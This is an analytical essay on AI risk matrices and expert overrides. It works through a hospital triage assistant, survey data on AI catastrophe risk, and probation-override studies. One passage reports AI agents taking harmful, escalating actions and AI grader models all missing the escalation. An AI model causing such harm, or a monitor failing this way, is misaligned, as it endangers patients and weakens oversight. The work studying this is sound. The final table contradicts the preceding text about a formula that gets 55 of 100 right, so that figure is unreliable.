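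Security specialists go further by not asking for an overall rating. In the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), assessors answer separate questions about a software flaw, and a formula produces the score. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) tests an extended version for AI agents that make payments. After two practice examples, eight people from universities and industry answered 11 CVSS questions and ten more about AI agents for each threat. The severity bands the researchers calculated from these answers matched one original assessor's bands in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%).

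The 92.5% agreement is encouraging for anyone who wants assessors to answer factual questions and a rule to set the rating. But this figure is raw agreement, not corrected for chance, and the original assessor could have been wrong. Broad bands also make agreement easier, because two people can answer several questions differently and still land in the same band. A grid that rated everything Medium would produce perfect agreement but couldn't separate high risks from low ones. An organisation that merges categories to make its raters look more consistent therefore increases range compression, where very different risks get the same rating.

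*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) applies the same idea to ordinary risk matrices. It lists 64 factors that an assessor can look up, such as the number of users, the sensitivity of the data and whether anyone has tested for bias. As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one level for each factor that applies. If a system has many users and its data are very sensitive and very valuable, the impact of a leak is rated at least 4.

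Assessors then have to show their evidence, which is a clear improvement on picking a number by feel. The counting rule is weaker, because splitting "sensitive data" into two factors raises the rating by a level, and four reasons why a failure might happen don't add up to a probability. Murphy and Matthews expect ratings to become more consistent, but acknowledge that the framework still needs testing in real organisations.

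### When everyone agrees and is wrong

A hospital needs risk ratings that are accurate as well as reliable. Five clinicians who all learned from the same misleading trial could give the assistant the same wrong rating.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) reports a test in which three AI models read logs of other AI agents' actions and graded the severity of each incident. The models agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.91, and each matched the correct grade more than 85% of the time. Yet all three gave a 4 to every incident that deserved a 6. In these incidents one harmful action led to something worse, but the models graded the worst single step and did not account for the escalation. Because all three made the same mistake, comparing their grades with one another would not have revealed it, and the researchers found it by checking the grades against a set of correct answers.

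For the same reason, it means little that an AI rater agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* makes this comparison for the AI system that grades the severity of reported incidents in its public tracker, but it gives no figure and says an article will follow. If two experts agree as little as the psychiatrists did, an AI system could match their level of agreement and still rate severity poorly.

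Correct answers about serious harm are hard to get. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only marginally better than chance, even though they knew the patients. The hospital expects too few deaths to check its own estimate against experience, but it can check parts of that estimate. Reviewing a few hundred old cases would show how often the assistant misses an emergency and how often each clinician's guess about that was close.

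### Spreading 100 points over five levels

A single tick on a form also hides how unsure the rater is. Suppose two clinicians rate the impact of a missed emergency, and both think a harmless delay is the most likely result. With one tick each, they would choose the same impact level. But if they divided 100 points among the levels, one might put 3 points on a death and the other 15, a fivefold disagreement about the outcome that matters most.

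Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to 2030, and each expert rated only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 points across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The top level meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses.

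If current practices continued, three risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 on a five-level scale. But the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% to weapons and cyberattacks, and 16.6% to competition between developers. A matrix that used only the average severity of each risk would hide these differences.

Saeri and colleagues say that the typical expected severity was around the middle level, "substantial", but that experts disagreed sharply about catastrophe. For dangerous capabilities, the confidence interval around the average estimated chance of catastrophe runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. If all 120 experts who claimed knowledge of that risk rated it, an interval of that width implies that individual estimates had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. Some experts must have put the chance of catastrophe close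 to zero, and others probably put it above half.

Some of the disagreement may come from the scale. One expert could be thinking of a million deaths and another of a $100 billion loss. The scale treats these as equally bad, which implies a value of $100,000 per death. A loss of $50 billion falls into a gap between the top two levels. The researchers raised the threshold for catastrophic losses after pilot testing because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

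The study followed the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and then answer again. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed them all. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and the written comments, sometimes with an AI-generated summary. They could then change their own earlier ratings, which the survey had filled in for them.

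The published averages don't show how far this feedback changed anyone's ratings. Even if they did, the reasons would be unclear. Experts might converge because they had learned something or because they didn't want to stand out, and they might keep a rating because they were convinced of it or because leaving it unchanged was easier. The final results do show that experts still disagreed widely about catastrophe after three rounds of feedback.

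Saeri and colleagues also asked who was most vulnerable to each risk, on an ordinary five-point scale. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the combinations with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The difference is partly due to how the researchers defined consensus. At least 90% of the experts had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to choose the median itself. When the median is the top category, at least half of the experts must have chosen it, which is already close to the 60% threshold.

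The panel's average may be inaccurate even though 272 people contributed to it. The researchers point out that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they were estimating a far worse event, with about 800 million deaths.

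### Reading the finished matrix

Risks on a matrix are easier to compare when the axis labels grow in proportion to the scale. In their second experiment, Sutherland and colleagues gave 1,273 people 18 questions that involved comparing risks, such as which of two flood risks a council had reduced more, and told everyone that each level on the axes stood for a fivefold increase. People who saw the levels labelled 1 to 5 got 7.6 questions right on average, and those who saw labels from 1 to 625 got 10.4. The second group's advantage remained when the researchers left out the questions that people could answer by reading the 1 to 625 labels off the axis.

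Moving the definitions from a separate key onto the axes made no overall difference. Even with the better labels, people got more than two-fifths of the answers wrong, so a matrix sent to a hospital board should probably come with a sentence or two explaining how much bigger one risk is than another.

These experiments tested how people read ratings, so they don't show whether better labels help people assign ratings. The hospital could label its likelihood levels this way, but not its impact levels, which are only ordinal.

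### A procedure for the hospital

Five clinicians could rate the assistant in six steps. The evidence for the steps is uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Test the raters on shared cases with known answers | Good for finding errors: this is how a blind spot came to light in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* |
| Rate alone | Prevents raters from copying each other, but none of these studies compared it with rating as a group |
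| Write down the reasons | Interviews explained much of the psychiatrists' disagreement, but nobody tested whether writing reasons improves ratings |
| Discuss the differences | Can expose misunderstandings, but can also produce conformity |
| Rate again, alone | Saeri and colleagues did this twice, without a comparison group |
| Keep the spread as well as the middle value | Follows from arithmetic: risks with the same average can have very different chances of catastrophe |

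The test cases should include some that are easy to underrate, such as a small fault that sets off a larger one. The test cases also reveal raters who are consistently strict or lenient. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, one of the four raters gave noticeably higher scores on the main scale than the rest. The researchers used the median, which one unusual rater can't shift very far.

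Suppose the clinicians estimate how many patients a year would die after the assistant marks an emergency as routine, before the hospital adds the nurse's check. At this hospital, 0.05 deaths a year or more is High:

| Clinician | First estimate | Reason | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | Staff would notice most very sick patients anyway | 0.02 |
| B | 0.04 | The assistant did well in its trial | 0.06 |
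| C | 0.10 | Multiplied the expected misses by the death rate | 0.10 |
| D | 0.15 | The trial included few patients with limited English | 0.15 |
| E | 0.60 | Counted every death after a miss, whatever the cause | 0.12 |

E had misread the question, which counts only deaths caused by the delay. B hadn't thought of D's point about language and raised the estimate. The median was 0.10 before and after the discussion, but the highest estimate fell from 30 times the lowest to 7.5 times, and the number of clinicians who rated the risk High rose from three to four. A hospital that kept only the median would see no effect from the discussion.

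A still disagrees, and the others shouldn't press for a unanimous answer. Jafari and colleagues recommend treating strong disagreement as a reason for closer human review, which is more useful than averaging the ratings. The form could read "High; one of five says Medium; 0.02 to 0.15 deaths a year", with A's reason beside it. That reason is a factual claim, so the hospital can test it. Staff could run the assistant in the background for a month, without letting it affect anyone's care, and record how often they spot a very sick patient it marked as routine.

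## Writing the rule for expert override of safety-critical ratings

The hospital's form can record that its clinicians disagree, but the hospital has to act on a single risk level. Some organisations let an expert replace that level when lives are at stake. If the hospital wants to allow this, it should decide who the expert is and what would justify a change before any project is waiting for approval, because by then everyone involved will have an interest in the answer.

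### Four rules that share a name

AI guidance has no settled definition of "expert override", and software companies use the word "override" for opposite things. In ServiceNow's *Override model ratings* (2026), staff in two governance roles can replace a model's risk rating by hand at any stage of the model's life, whenever "business context or expert judgment" calls for it. In ValidMind's *Working with risk tiering*, "override rules" are written into a template before anyone rates a system by an administrator, who can't change the template after publishing it. These rules don't allow for judgement of individual cases.

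At least four different rules can change the level that a matrix gives:

| Rule | What changes the level | Effect on the hospital's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Free expert override | A named person's decision about one case | The head of patient safety raises Medium to High after learning something the ratings leave out |
| Minimum-level rule | The impact, whatever the likelihood | A possible death stays at Medium or above, however rarely the assistant fails |
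| Automatic trigger | The type of use | The assistant gets a full safety review because it sorts emergency patients |
| Higher rating when in doubt | The raters' own uncertainty | An estimate of 0.048 deaths a year is so close to the limit of 0.05 that the team chooses High |

The US government uses an automatic trigger. Its April 2025 memorandum on federal AI, M-25-21, created a single category for AI that requires extra care, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) calls "high-impact AI". Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* explains that the memorandum presumes AI is high-impact when it affects patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment. A federal hospital's triage assistant would therefore qualify without anyone estimating the likelihood of harm. This trigger is hard to dispute, but it doesn't distinguish a good triage assistant from a bad one,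 and it misses dangerous uses that aren't listed.

A minimum-level rule can be built into the grid. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* reproduces such a grid from an older defence standard, with classes from A (worst) to D. A catastrophic accident is rated at least C, even if its likelihood is "incredible", while an equally unlikely critical accident is rated D. The same guidance includes a shipping grid with no minimum level. Assessors add a frequency number to a severity number, so an extremely remote catastrophe scores 5, the same as a minor accident about a thousand times as frequent.

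A floor is hard to set because almost any AI system could lead to a death. An AI tool that writes meeting notes could garble a drug name, and a nurse could act on the notes. If the hospital set its floor at High, it would have to stop nearly every project. A floor at Medium requires some safeguards and the medical director's signature, which is reasonable for any system that could plausibly lead to a death.

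Australian agencies choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree. Because risk estimates are uncertain, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly recommends that developers of the most capable models set the limit at a "substantial" level of risk, before a model reaches a "severe" one. For example, they could set it halfway to the ability of a human expert.

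When several people rate the same risk, choosing the highest rating lets the most worried rater decide. If each of five independent raters has a 10% chance of mistakenly calling a Medium risk High, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will. Australian agencies also take the highest of eight category ratings as the overall rating. With five raters and eight categories, even a 2% chance of a mistaken High on each rating would push 55% of Medium-risk systems up to High. Real raters tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers these figures, but an agency that consults more people should still expect higher ratings.

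### Why a grid needs a way out

A risk matrix rates a harm by its likelihood and impact, but sometimes a third fact matters more. For example, the supplier may be free to change the assistant's underlying model overnight without telling the hospital. Every hospital nearby may use the same model, so a fault would leave patients with nowhere else to go. A fault may be so hard to notice that it continues for a year.

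Raters can account for many new facts by correcting the ratings, without an override. If the nurse catches fewer misses in busy hours, the likelihood was wrong and the raters should correct it. An override is for concerns that the corrected ratings still don't capture. The Ministry of Defence similarly holds that matrices in general can help identify high-consequence issues for closer study, but shouldn't be the only technique used to examine them.

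An expert may also know that a risk in the lowest likelihood band, "rare", is close to the British toolkit's 5% limit, but cannot show this in the rating.

The third argument is about money. Suppose a safety review costs £20,000 and would prevent a harm worth £10 million, which is roughly the value of one death implied by the top band of the National Risk Register. The review pays for itself if

probability of the harm × chance that the review prevents it × cost of the harm > cost of the review

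A review that always works therefore pays above a probability of £20,000 ÷ £10 million = 0.2%. If it works half the time, it pays above 0.4%. All the risks in this table are "rare" on the British scale:

| Chance of the harm | Net gain if the review always works | Net gain if it works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | £380,000 | £180,000 |
| 0.4% | £20,000 | £0 |
| 0.2% | £0 | −£10,000 |
| 0.01% | −£19,000 | −£19,500 |

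A rating of "rare" can't show which side of the line a risk is on, and finer bands would do better. The National Risk Register has a boundary at exactly 0.2%, and the hospital in effect has the same one, because its rating for a risk of death changes from Low to Medium at 0.002 expected deaths a year. Good scales therefore reduce the need for overrides, and an organisation that repeatedly overrides "rare" should probably rewrite its likelihood scale.

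The thresholds depend on the assumptions. At £2 million per death, they become 1% and 2%. If a review protects patients for five years instead of one, the yearly chance needed to justify it falls to about a fifth of its one-year value.

Delay can matter much more than the reviewer's fee. Suppose the assistant would save 0.2 lives a year by getting very sick patients seen sooner. A three-month delay would then lose 0.05 lives, or £500,000 at the same value, and raise the break-even probability from 0.2% to 5.2%. A two-week review costs about £77,000 in delay, so it breaks even at roughly 1%. Anyone who raises a rating on a useful system should therefore have to work quickly.

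### The case against

A risk matrix is meant to limit personal judgement, but an override brings it back at the last step. Three psychiatrists who had practised together still gave the same chatbot answers very different scores, so an override by one expert may depend more on the expert than on the risk. Ratings also count for less if everyone knows that somebody can replace them, and raters may take less care over them.

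The more serious worry is that people will use overrides to get rid of inconvenient ratings. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, experts who know the grid may lean, consciously or not, towards estimates that attract less scrutiny from managers. A power to lower ratings would make this easier, since a project lead would only need to persuade one person instead of skewing the likelihood and impact estimates, which other people can check.

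Even an honest expert who is usually right can do harm by lowering ratings. Suppose ten risks look alike, and reviewing each one costs £20,000. Nine are harmless, but the tenth has a 4% chance of causing a £10 million loss, which its review would prevent. An expert who lowers all ten ratings, and so cancels the reviews, is right about nine of them and saves £200,000, but leaves an expected loss of £400,000. An expert who raises all ten is wrong about the same nine, but prevents that loss for £200,000. Long delays to useful systems could reverse this result, but otherwise raising a rating is much easier to justify than lowering one.

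Override decisions can also favor whoever argues hardest. A supplier can send a sales team with polished test results, while the night nurse who has seen the assistant fail twice may not even know about the decision. If the decision happens in a meeting, seniority and stamina also affect the outcome. Written reasons reduce this problem, particularly if the people who judge them took no part in the argument.

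These objections are strong against an unrestricted override that can raise or lower a rating, but weaker against one that can only raise it, for a stated reason, until somebody checks it. The restricted override still depends on judgement, but when an expert misjudges, the usual result is an unnecessary review.

### Precedents in human rights and military safety

Human-rights work gives severity priority over probability. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, a company that can't deal with all its harms at once should start with the most severe. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012) lists three things, any one of which can make a harm severe: its gravity, the number of people it affects, and any limit on restoring them to their earlier position. A low probability alone doesn't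 justify giving a severe harm less priority.

Testing whether a harm can be put right is useful for AI because it identifies cases that an impact scale may underrate. The hospital can't take back a leaked HIV diagnosis the way a department can refund a citizen whom its AI system overcharged. The five-risk table rated a leak of patients' symptoms Low, and this test would be a good reason to review that rating.

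However, the UN approach needs a limit if it is used as a rule for overrides. It covers what a company should work on first, not whether a project may go ahead. The guide suggests that companies prioritize a potentially severe impact "regardless of its probability". Taken literally, that would put a meteorite strike near the top of an employer's list, although the guide says elsewhere that probability can help set the order in some circumstances.

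The Council of Europe's method for assessing AI, known as HUDERIA, uses the UN's definition of severity but does not set priorities by severity alone. Under the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), teams use "relative probability and severity", which they may combine with a matrix, a calculation or fixed rules. The methodology suggests that the approach they choose could take account of grave harm to a few people as well as mild harm to many. That would cover a single death in a waiting room, which Australia's "severe" level would not. HUDERIA is not legally binding. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*, ministers approved in February 2026 a companion tool for finding risk factors.

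The US military handles inconvenient ratings differently. Under MIL-STD-882E, its current system safety standard, the rating stays as it is and a sufficiently senior official has to accept the risk. A program manager can accept a Medium or Low risk, but a program executive officer has to accept a Serious one, and the service's head of acquisition has to accept a High one. A representative of the equipment's future users must also formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.

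Accepting a High risk, unlike overriding its rating, leaves the rating at High. An official in a hurry therefore can't understate the danger and has to sign for it as a High risk. At one Air Force test centre, the commander approves High risks, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026) doesn't require the commander to consult anyone outside the centre first. Two higher safety offices receive a record of the decision within five working days, but they have no chance to object before it is made.

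Rules that name an official also need updating when that official's title or post changes. *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (AFACPO, 2026) reports that the Air Force renamed all its program executive officers on 4 July 2026 and is treating the two titles as equivalent in its process documents until the relevant policies change. If a hospital reorganises its management, its override rule could easily end up giving power to a post that no longer exists.

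US civilian agencies use waivers for a similar purpose. The law firm Wiley explains in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* that an agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more requirements for high-impact AI. The agency must publish the waiver, track it centrally and report it to the White House budget office. As with military acceptance, the system keeps its classification and someone is publicly accountable for the exception. In New South Wales, by contrast, an expert committee reviews AI systems with high or critical ratings but can only advise, as Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* explains.

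### A rule the hospital could adopt

The hospital could combine these ideas in a rule of eight clauses:

1. This rule applies to any risk of death or permanent injury.
2. The head of patient safety may raise the level of such a risk. A named deputy takes over if the head is away, has worked on the project or has left the post.
3. The reason must be a specific fact that the likelihood and impact ratings leave out, or one that makes the evidence behind them out of date. Doubt doesn't count if the raters have already dealt with it by choosing the higher level.
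4. One person may raise a risk by one level. Raising it from Low to High also takes the signature of a senior clinician from outside the project.
5. Nobody may use an override to lower a level. Anyone with new evidence may ask the raters to rate the risk again.
6. The new level takes effect at once. Three people from outside the project confirm or cancel it within ten working days. If they confirm it, they write down what evidence would end it.
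7. The form shows the original level, the new level, the reason, the evidence, any objections, and the names and dates.
8. Every six months, the hospital's board receives a list of all overrides, including those the panel cancelled and any requests that the head of patient safety refused.

Under clause 3, unexplained unease cannot stop a project, which will frustrate some good clinicians. Experienced nurses may feel uneasy about a system before they can say why, and sometimes they will be right. The head of patient safety can still respond to that unease by asking the raters to look again or by sending someone to watch the assistant at work.

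The ban on counting doubt twice matters because the hospital also tells its raters to choose the higher level when they are unsure. Suppose they estimate 0.048 deaths a year, worry about the margin and choose High. If somebody later overrides a different rating on the same project because "the estimates are rough", the same uncertainty has been counted twice. With enough cautious rules applied together, everything is rated High, and the ratings no longer help anyone decide what to review first.

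The one-level limit in clause 4 restrains an overcautious expert, but a newly discovered fact might make a Low risk plainly intolerable, so the rule allows a larger increase with a second signature. Clause 6 sets a deadline for the panel to limit delay. If the panel misses it, the higher level should stand, since otherwise a project team could defeat an override by answering questions slowly.

The rule has no clause for accepting a High risk because this hospital doesn't use the assistant with patients while any risk is High. An organisation that allows exceptions should add a military-style clause that names the official who must sign and leaves the risk level unchanged. It would also do well to copy the American requirement to publish. The British toolkit recommends naming an AI governance officer to oversee a department's processes and leaving risk appetite to senior leaders. A department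 could divide authority the same way, letting the governance officer raise a risk level but allowing only a senior leader to accept a High risk.

### When the supplier replaces the model

Suppose the hospital adds a second nurse to the check, and the two nurses now catch nine in ten of the assistant's misses at all hours. Expected deaths from missed emergencies fall to 0.01 a year. Delays caused by false alarms add 0.02 and outages add 0.003, for a total of 0.033. All five clinicians' estimates of that total are between 0.02 and 0.045, so they all agree on a rating of Medium. The medical director signs, and the hospital starts using the assistant.

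In March the supplier announces that it will replace the underlying model in four weeks. The hospital's evidence comes from a trial and a month of running the assistant in the background, both with the old model. The head of patient safety raises the new version's rating from Medium to High. The override meets clause 3 because the model change puts the evidence out of date. Asking the clinicians to rate again wouldn't help yet, since they know nothing about how the new model handles this hospital's patients.

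The project lead objects that the new model scores better than the old one on the supplier's medical tests, and the objection is recorded on the form. The panel decides that the scores are a good reason to expect the new version to do well, but don't show how it handles patients who describe chest pain in broken English on a tablet. The panel confirms the override and asks for a test on 200 past emergencies, about a year's worth.

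The panel also sets the passing score in advance. The total has to stay below 0.05 deaths a year, and false alarms and outages already account for 0.023, which leaves 0.027 for missed emergencies. If nurses catch nine in ten misses, and one in 40 of the rest leads to a death, the new version can miss at most 5.4% of the 200 emergencies a year. If it misses five or fewer of the 200 test cases, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below that limit. Because the nurses may not be as good at spotting a new kind of mistake, they also review each missed case and say whether they would have caught it.

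The test costs £20,000. If the new version missed one emergency in ten instead of one in 50, expected deaths from misses would rise from 0.01 to 0.05 a year. At £10 million per death, that increase amounts to £400,000 a year. Nobody knows the chance of such a decline, but the test pays for itself in the first year if it is above 5%. On money alone the decision is close, and testing would be a poor choice if patients had to do without the assistant in the meantime. But the supplier agrees to keep the old version running for another month, so the delay has almost no downside.

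The new version misses three of the 200 emergencies, and the nurses say they would have caught all three. The clinicians rate it Medium, the override ends, and the hospital switches to the new version two weeks later than planned. The form keeps the whole history, and the board's six-monthly list includes the case among the overrides whose reviews found no problem.

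## What overrides do to consistency and accuracy

The hospital has used its override rule once, and the test that followed found nothing wrong with the new model. One case isn't enough to tell whether the head of patient safety has good judgement. Over many cases, overrides could make ratings less consistent, because different reviewers raise the ratings of different risks. They could also make ratings less accurate, if the new levels match the real danger less well than the old ones.

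### How overrides reduce agreement

Suppose two teams rate the same 100 risks. They choose the same level for 80 and differ by one level on the other 20. Each team's safety expert then raises 10% of the team's ratings by one level. Assume that the experts choose independently, that every rating is equally likely to go up, and that none is already at the top level.

Where the teams agreed, they still agree if both experts raise the rating or neither does. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so on average 65.6 of the 80 agreements remain. Where the teams differed, they now agree if only the lower rating goes up. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, which adds an average of 1.8 agreements.

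| Before the overrides | Same level after | One level apart | Two levels apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 risks with the same level | 65.6 | 14.4 | 0 |
| 20 risks one level apart | 1.8 | 16.4 | 1.8 |
| All 100 | 67.4 | 30.8 | 1.8 |

Agreement falls from 80 to about 67, even though each expert changed only 10% of the ratings. If each raised only 2%, agreement would fall to about 77.

Overrides reduce agreement less when the experts pick the same risks. Two experts who each choose ten at random will have about one in common. If they have five in common, agreement falls only to 73, and if they choose the same ten, it stays at 80, because raising both ratings leaves the gap between them unchanged. A written trigger such as "the supplier can replace the model without notice" therefore protects agreement if both experts know the same facts about the supplier.

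A trigger that sets a rating to a fixed level, instead of raising the rating by one level, can even increase agreement. If it applies to ten risks and the teams had rated two of them differently, moving all ten to High raises agreement to 82.

### Officers who disagreed about exceptions

The British toolkit dates from September 2026, so nobody has yet been able to compare several years of its overridden ratings with later harm. Probation services have had much longer to collect such data. Their officers use tools to score how likely a person is to reoffend, and most of these tools let an officer override the result.

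In *Assessing the risk of sexual offenders on community supervision* (2007), Karl Hanson, Andrew Harris and colleagues followed 991 men under supervision in Canada, Alaska and Iowa. Officers scored each man on set scales and could then raise or lower his risk level for "exceptional circumstances", which they had to judge for themselves. Experts later reviewed 92 of the files and decided what the scores should have been.

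| What the officers rated | Agreement with reviewers (ICC) |
|---|---|
| Fixed facts, such as past offences | 0.91 |
| Slow-changing traits, such as impulsiveness | 0.89 |
| Whether to override | 0.15 |

The officers rated people consistently when they had scoring rules, even on a trait as hard to define as impulsiveness, but their agreement with the reviewers on overrides was barely better than chance. The reviewers had seen the officers' decisions and could question them, which should have raised agreement. Some of the gap may be statistical, since an ICC can be low when almost every answer is "no change".

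A separate form also let the officers write in any short-term warning sign they considered important for a particular man. They did so in 75% of 7,050 assessments, and their entries were not significantly related to any kind of reoffending.

### Accuracy before and after an override

*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), the largest of these studies, covers 259,571 people under US federal supervision. It examined a tool that adds up 15 factors, including criminal history, employment and drug use, and sorts people into four risk levels. Officers overrode the tool's rating for 10.6% of these people, nearly always raising it. Some overrides followed a court policy on particular groups, mainly people convicted of sex offences. The rest were discretionary, and the officer had to justify them in writing. A supervisor had to approve every override.

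To measure accuracy, the researchers used the area under the curve (AUC). Pick one person whom police arrested within two years and one whom they did not. The AUC is the chance that the arrested person had the higher rating, with a tie counting as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. These are the results for the people whose level changed:

| Reason for the override | People | AUC of original levels | AUC of new levels |
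|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence (policy) | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Violence, mental illness or youth (policy) | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The sex-offence policy did the most damage. It put 93% of the people it affected in the top level, and a rating shared by nearly everyone can't separate the dangerous from the harmless. A shared trigger keeps raters in agreement, but this one did so by discarding correct information from the tool. A hospital that automatically rated every clinical AI system High would make the same mistake. The federal courts have since changed the policy, and officers now finish a background investigation before setting a level for people convicted of sex offences.

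Discretionary overrides did less harm, partly because most of them moved people up by only one level. They still made the ratings worse.

An earlier study that Cohen wrote with two other colleagues shows more directly what went wrong. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (2016), compared arrests within a year among people whose level an officer had raised and people whose level stayed the same:

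| Original level | Arrested, level unchanged | Arrested, level raised to High |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | – |

In each row, the people whom officers moved to High were no more likely to be arrested than those whose ratings they left unchanged. The pattern was the same for violent offences, including homicide and rape, which officers might care more about preventing than misdemeanours, even when the risk is small. Police arrested 0.6% of low-risk people for violence whether or not an officer had moved them to High, compared with 8.7% of those the tool had rated High.

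A better defence of the officers is that the people they moved up may really have been dangerous, and the extra attention may have stopped them from reoffending. Low-risk people moved to High had 3.1 contacts a month with or about them, compared with 1.1 for low-risk people whose level stayed the same. Of all the low-risk people whose level officers raised by any amount, 55% received treatment paid for by the probation office, compared with 10% of those whose level stayed the same. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15.0% under both the old levels and the new ones. But the matching rates are not evidence against it, because both totals count the same people and the same arrests.

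The table gives a stronger reason for doubt. If the low-risk people moved to High had been as dangerous as others at that level, supervision would have had to cut their arrest rate from 32% to about 4%. It would also have had to bring all three groups to almost exactly the rates the tool predicted. Yet people whom the tool rated High had slightly more contact, 3.3 times a month, and police still arrested 32% of them. A smaller benefit is possible if the officers picked people who were slightly riskier than they looked and supervision removed the difference.

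Misplaced caution also uses up attention that could go elsewhere. Officers moved 1,272 low-risk people to High, and police arrested about 53 of them within a year. Among the same number of people whom officers left at moderate, police would have arrested about 267.

Studies of other tools mostly point the same way. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, looked at a widely used Canadian tool, and Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, at the version used in Ontario. Guay and Parent (2018), in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, studied the Canadian tool again. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues summarise these studies, except for Orton's, along with one of young people in Ohio:

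| Study | People | Ratings overridden | Prediction after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wormith and colleagues | 26,150 | 35.1% for sex offences, 15.1% for others | Worse on every measure |
| Orton and colleagues | 40,539 | 15.4% | Generally worse |
| Guay and Parent | 3,646 | 6.5% | Worse for the people affected |
| Ohio | 11,008 | 7% | Worse, but not significantly |

In Guay and Parent's study, 144 of the 237 overrides lowered the risk level. Officers in the other adult studies mostly raised it, so those studies leave open whether officers are better at spotting people who are safer than their ratings suggest. Guay and Parent's sample was smaller, but in it overrides did not improve accuracy even though officers made them in both directions.

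Two things weaken the evidence. The samples in the two US federal studies overlap, so they don't count as separate confirmations. Many of the researchers also had a stake in the tools. Hanson and Harris developed the scales they tested, Wormith received royalties from sales of the Canadian tool, and several of the US researchers work for the office that runs federal probation. None of this makes the arrest figures wrong, but these researchers had reason to welcome a finding that the tool outperforms the officer.

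### The broken leg

The best-known argument for overrides comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who otherwise championed formulas. In his example, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who then learns that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

The broken-leg example works because anyone can check the injury, it almost settles the question, and it is too rare for the formula to include. Orton and colleagues give an equivalent from probation, a person with a high score who is physically incapacitated. The hospital's rule requires the same kind of fact, a specific reason that the ratings leave out.

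People tend to see more "broken legs", or exceptions that make a formula's prediction wrong, than there are. Suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 90 right, and an expert reverses ten of them. Two are real broken legs. The other eight are ordinary cases in which the expert saw something that seemed important, and the formula is right on about nine in ten of such cases. On average, the reversals correct 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 mistakes and introduce 7.2 new ones, so the number of correct predictions falls from 90 to about 86, even though the expert found both broken legs.

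The reversals improve accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert picks. This formula is wrong in only a tenth of all cases, so the expert would have to be good at finding its mistakes.

Research comparing experts with formulas gives little reason to expect overrides to improve accuracy. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) and found that the formula almost always did at least as well as the expert. Grove, Zald and colleagues found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average in studies of health and behaviour. The formula was substantially better in 33–47% of those studies, depending on the analysis.

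But these reviews compare a person with a formula. Someone who overrides a rating has already seen the formula's answer and changes it only occasionally, which ought to be easier than predicting from scratch. *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, 2007) reviewed 79 samples but left out adjusted scores because too few researchers had studied them. It found that experts predicted better, on average, if they rated a fixed list of factors before forming an overall view. Experts without a list were consistently the least accurate. The head of patient safety could likewise work through a short list of questions before deciding on an override.

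### Would the same happen with AI ratings?

Researchers had checked the probation tools' scores against thousands of arrests and found that people with higher scores reoffended more often, so an override replaced a fairly good prediction. Most AI risk matrices have not been shown to predict outcomes in this way. The hospital's rating rests on five clinicians' estimates, which nobody has compared with later deaths.

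This makes a large difference to the value of an override. Suppose the expert with the two broken legs reverses ten predictions from a much worse formula, which gets only 55 of its 100 right and does no better on the eight ordinary cases:

| Correct before | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes introduced | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 85.6 |
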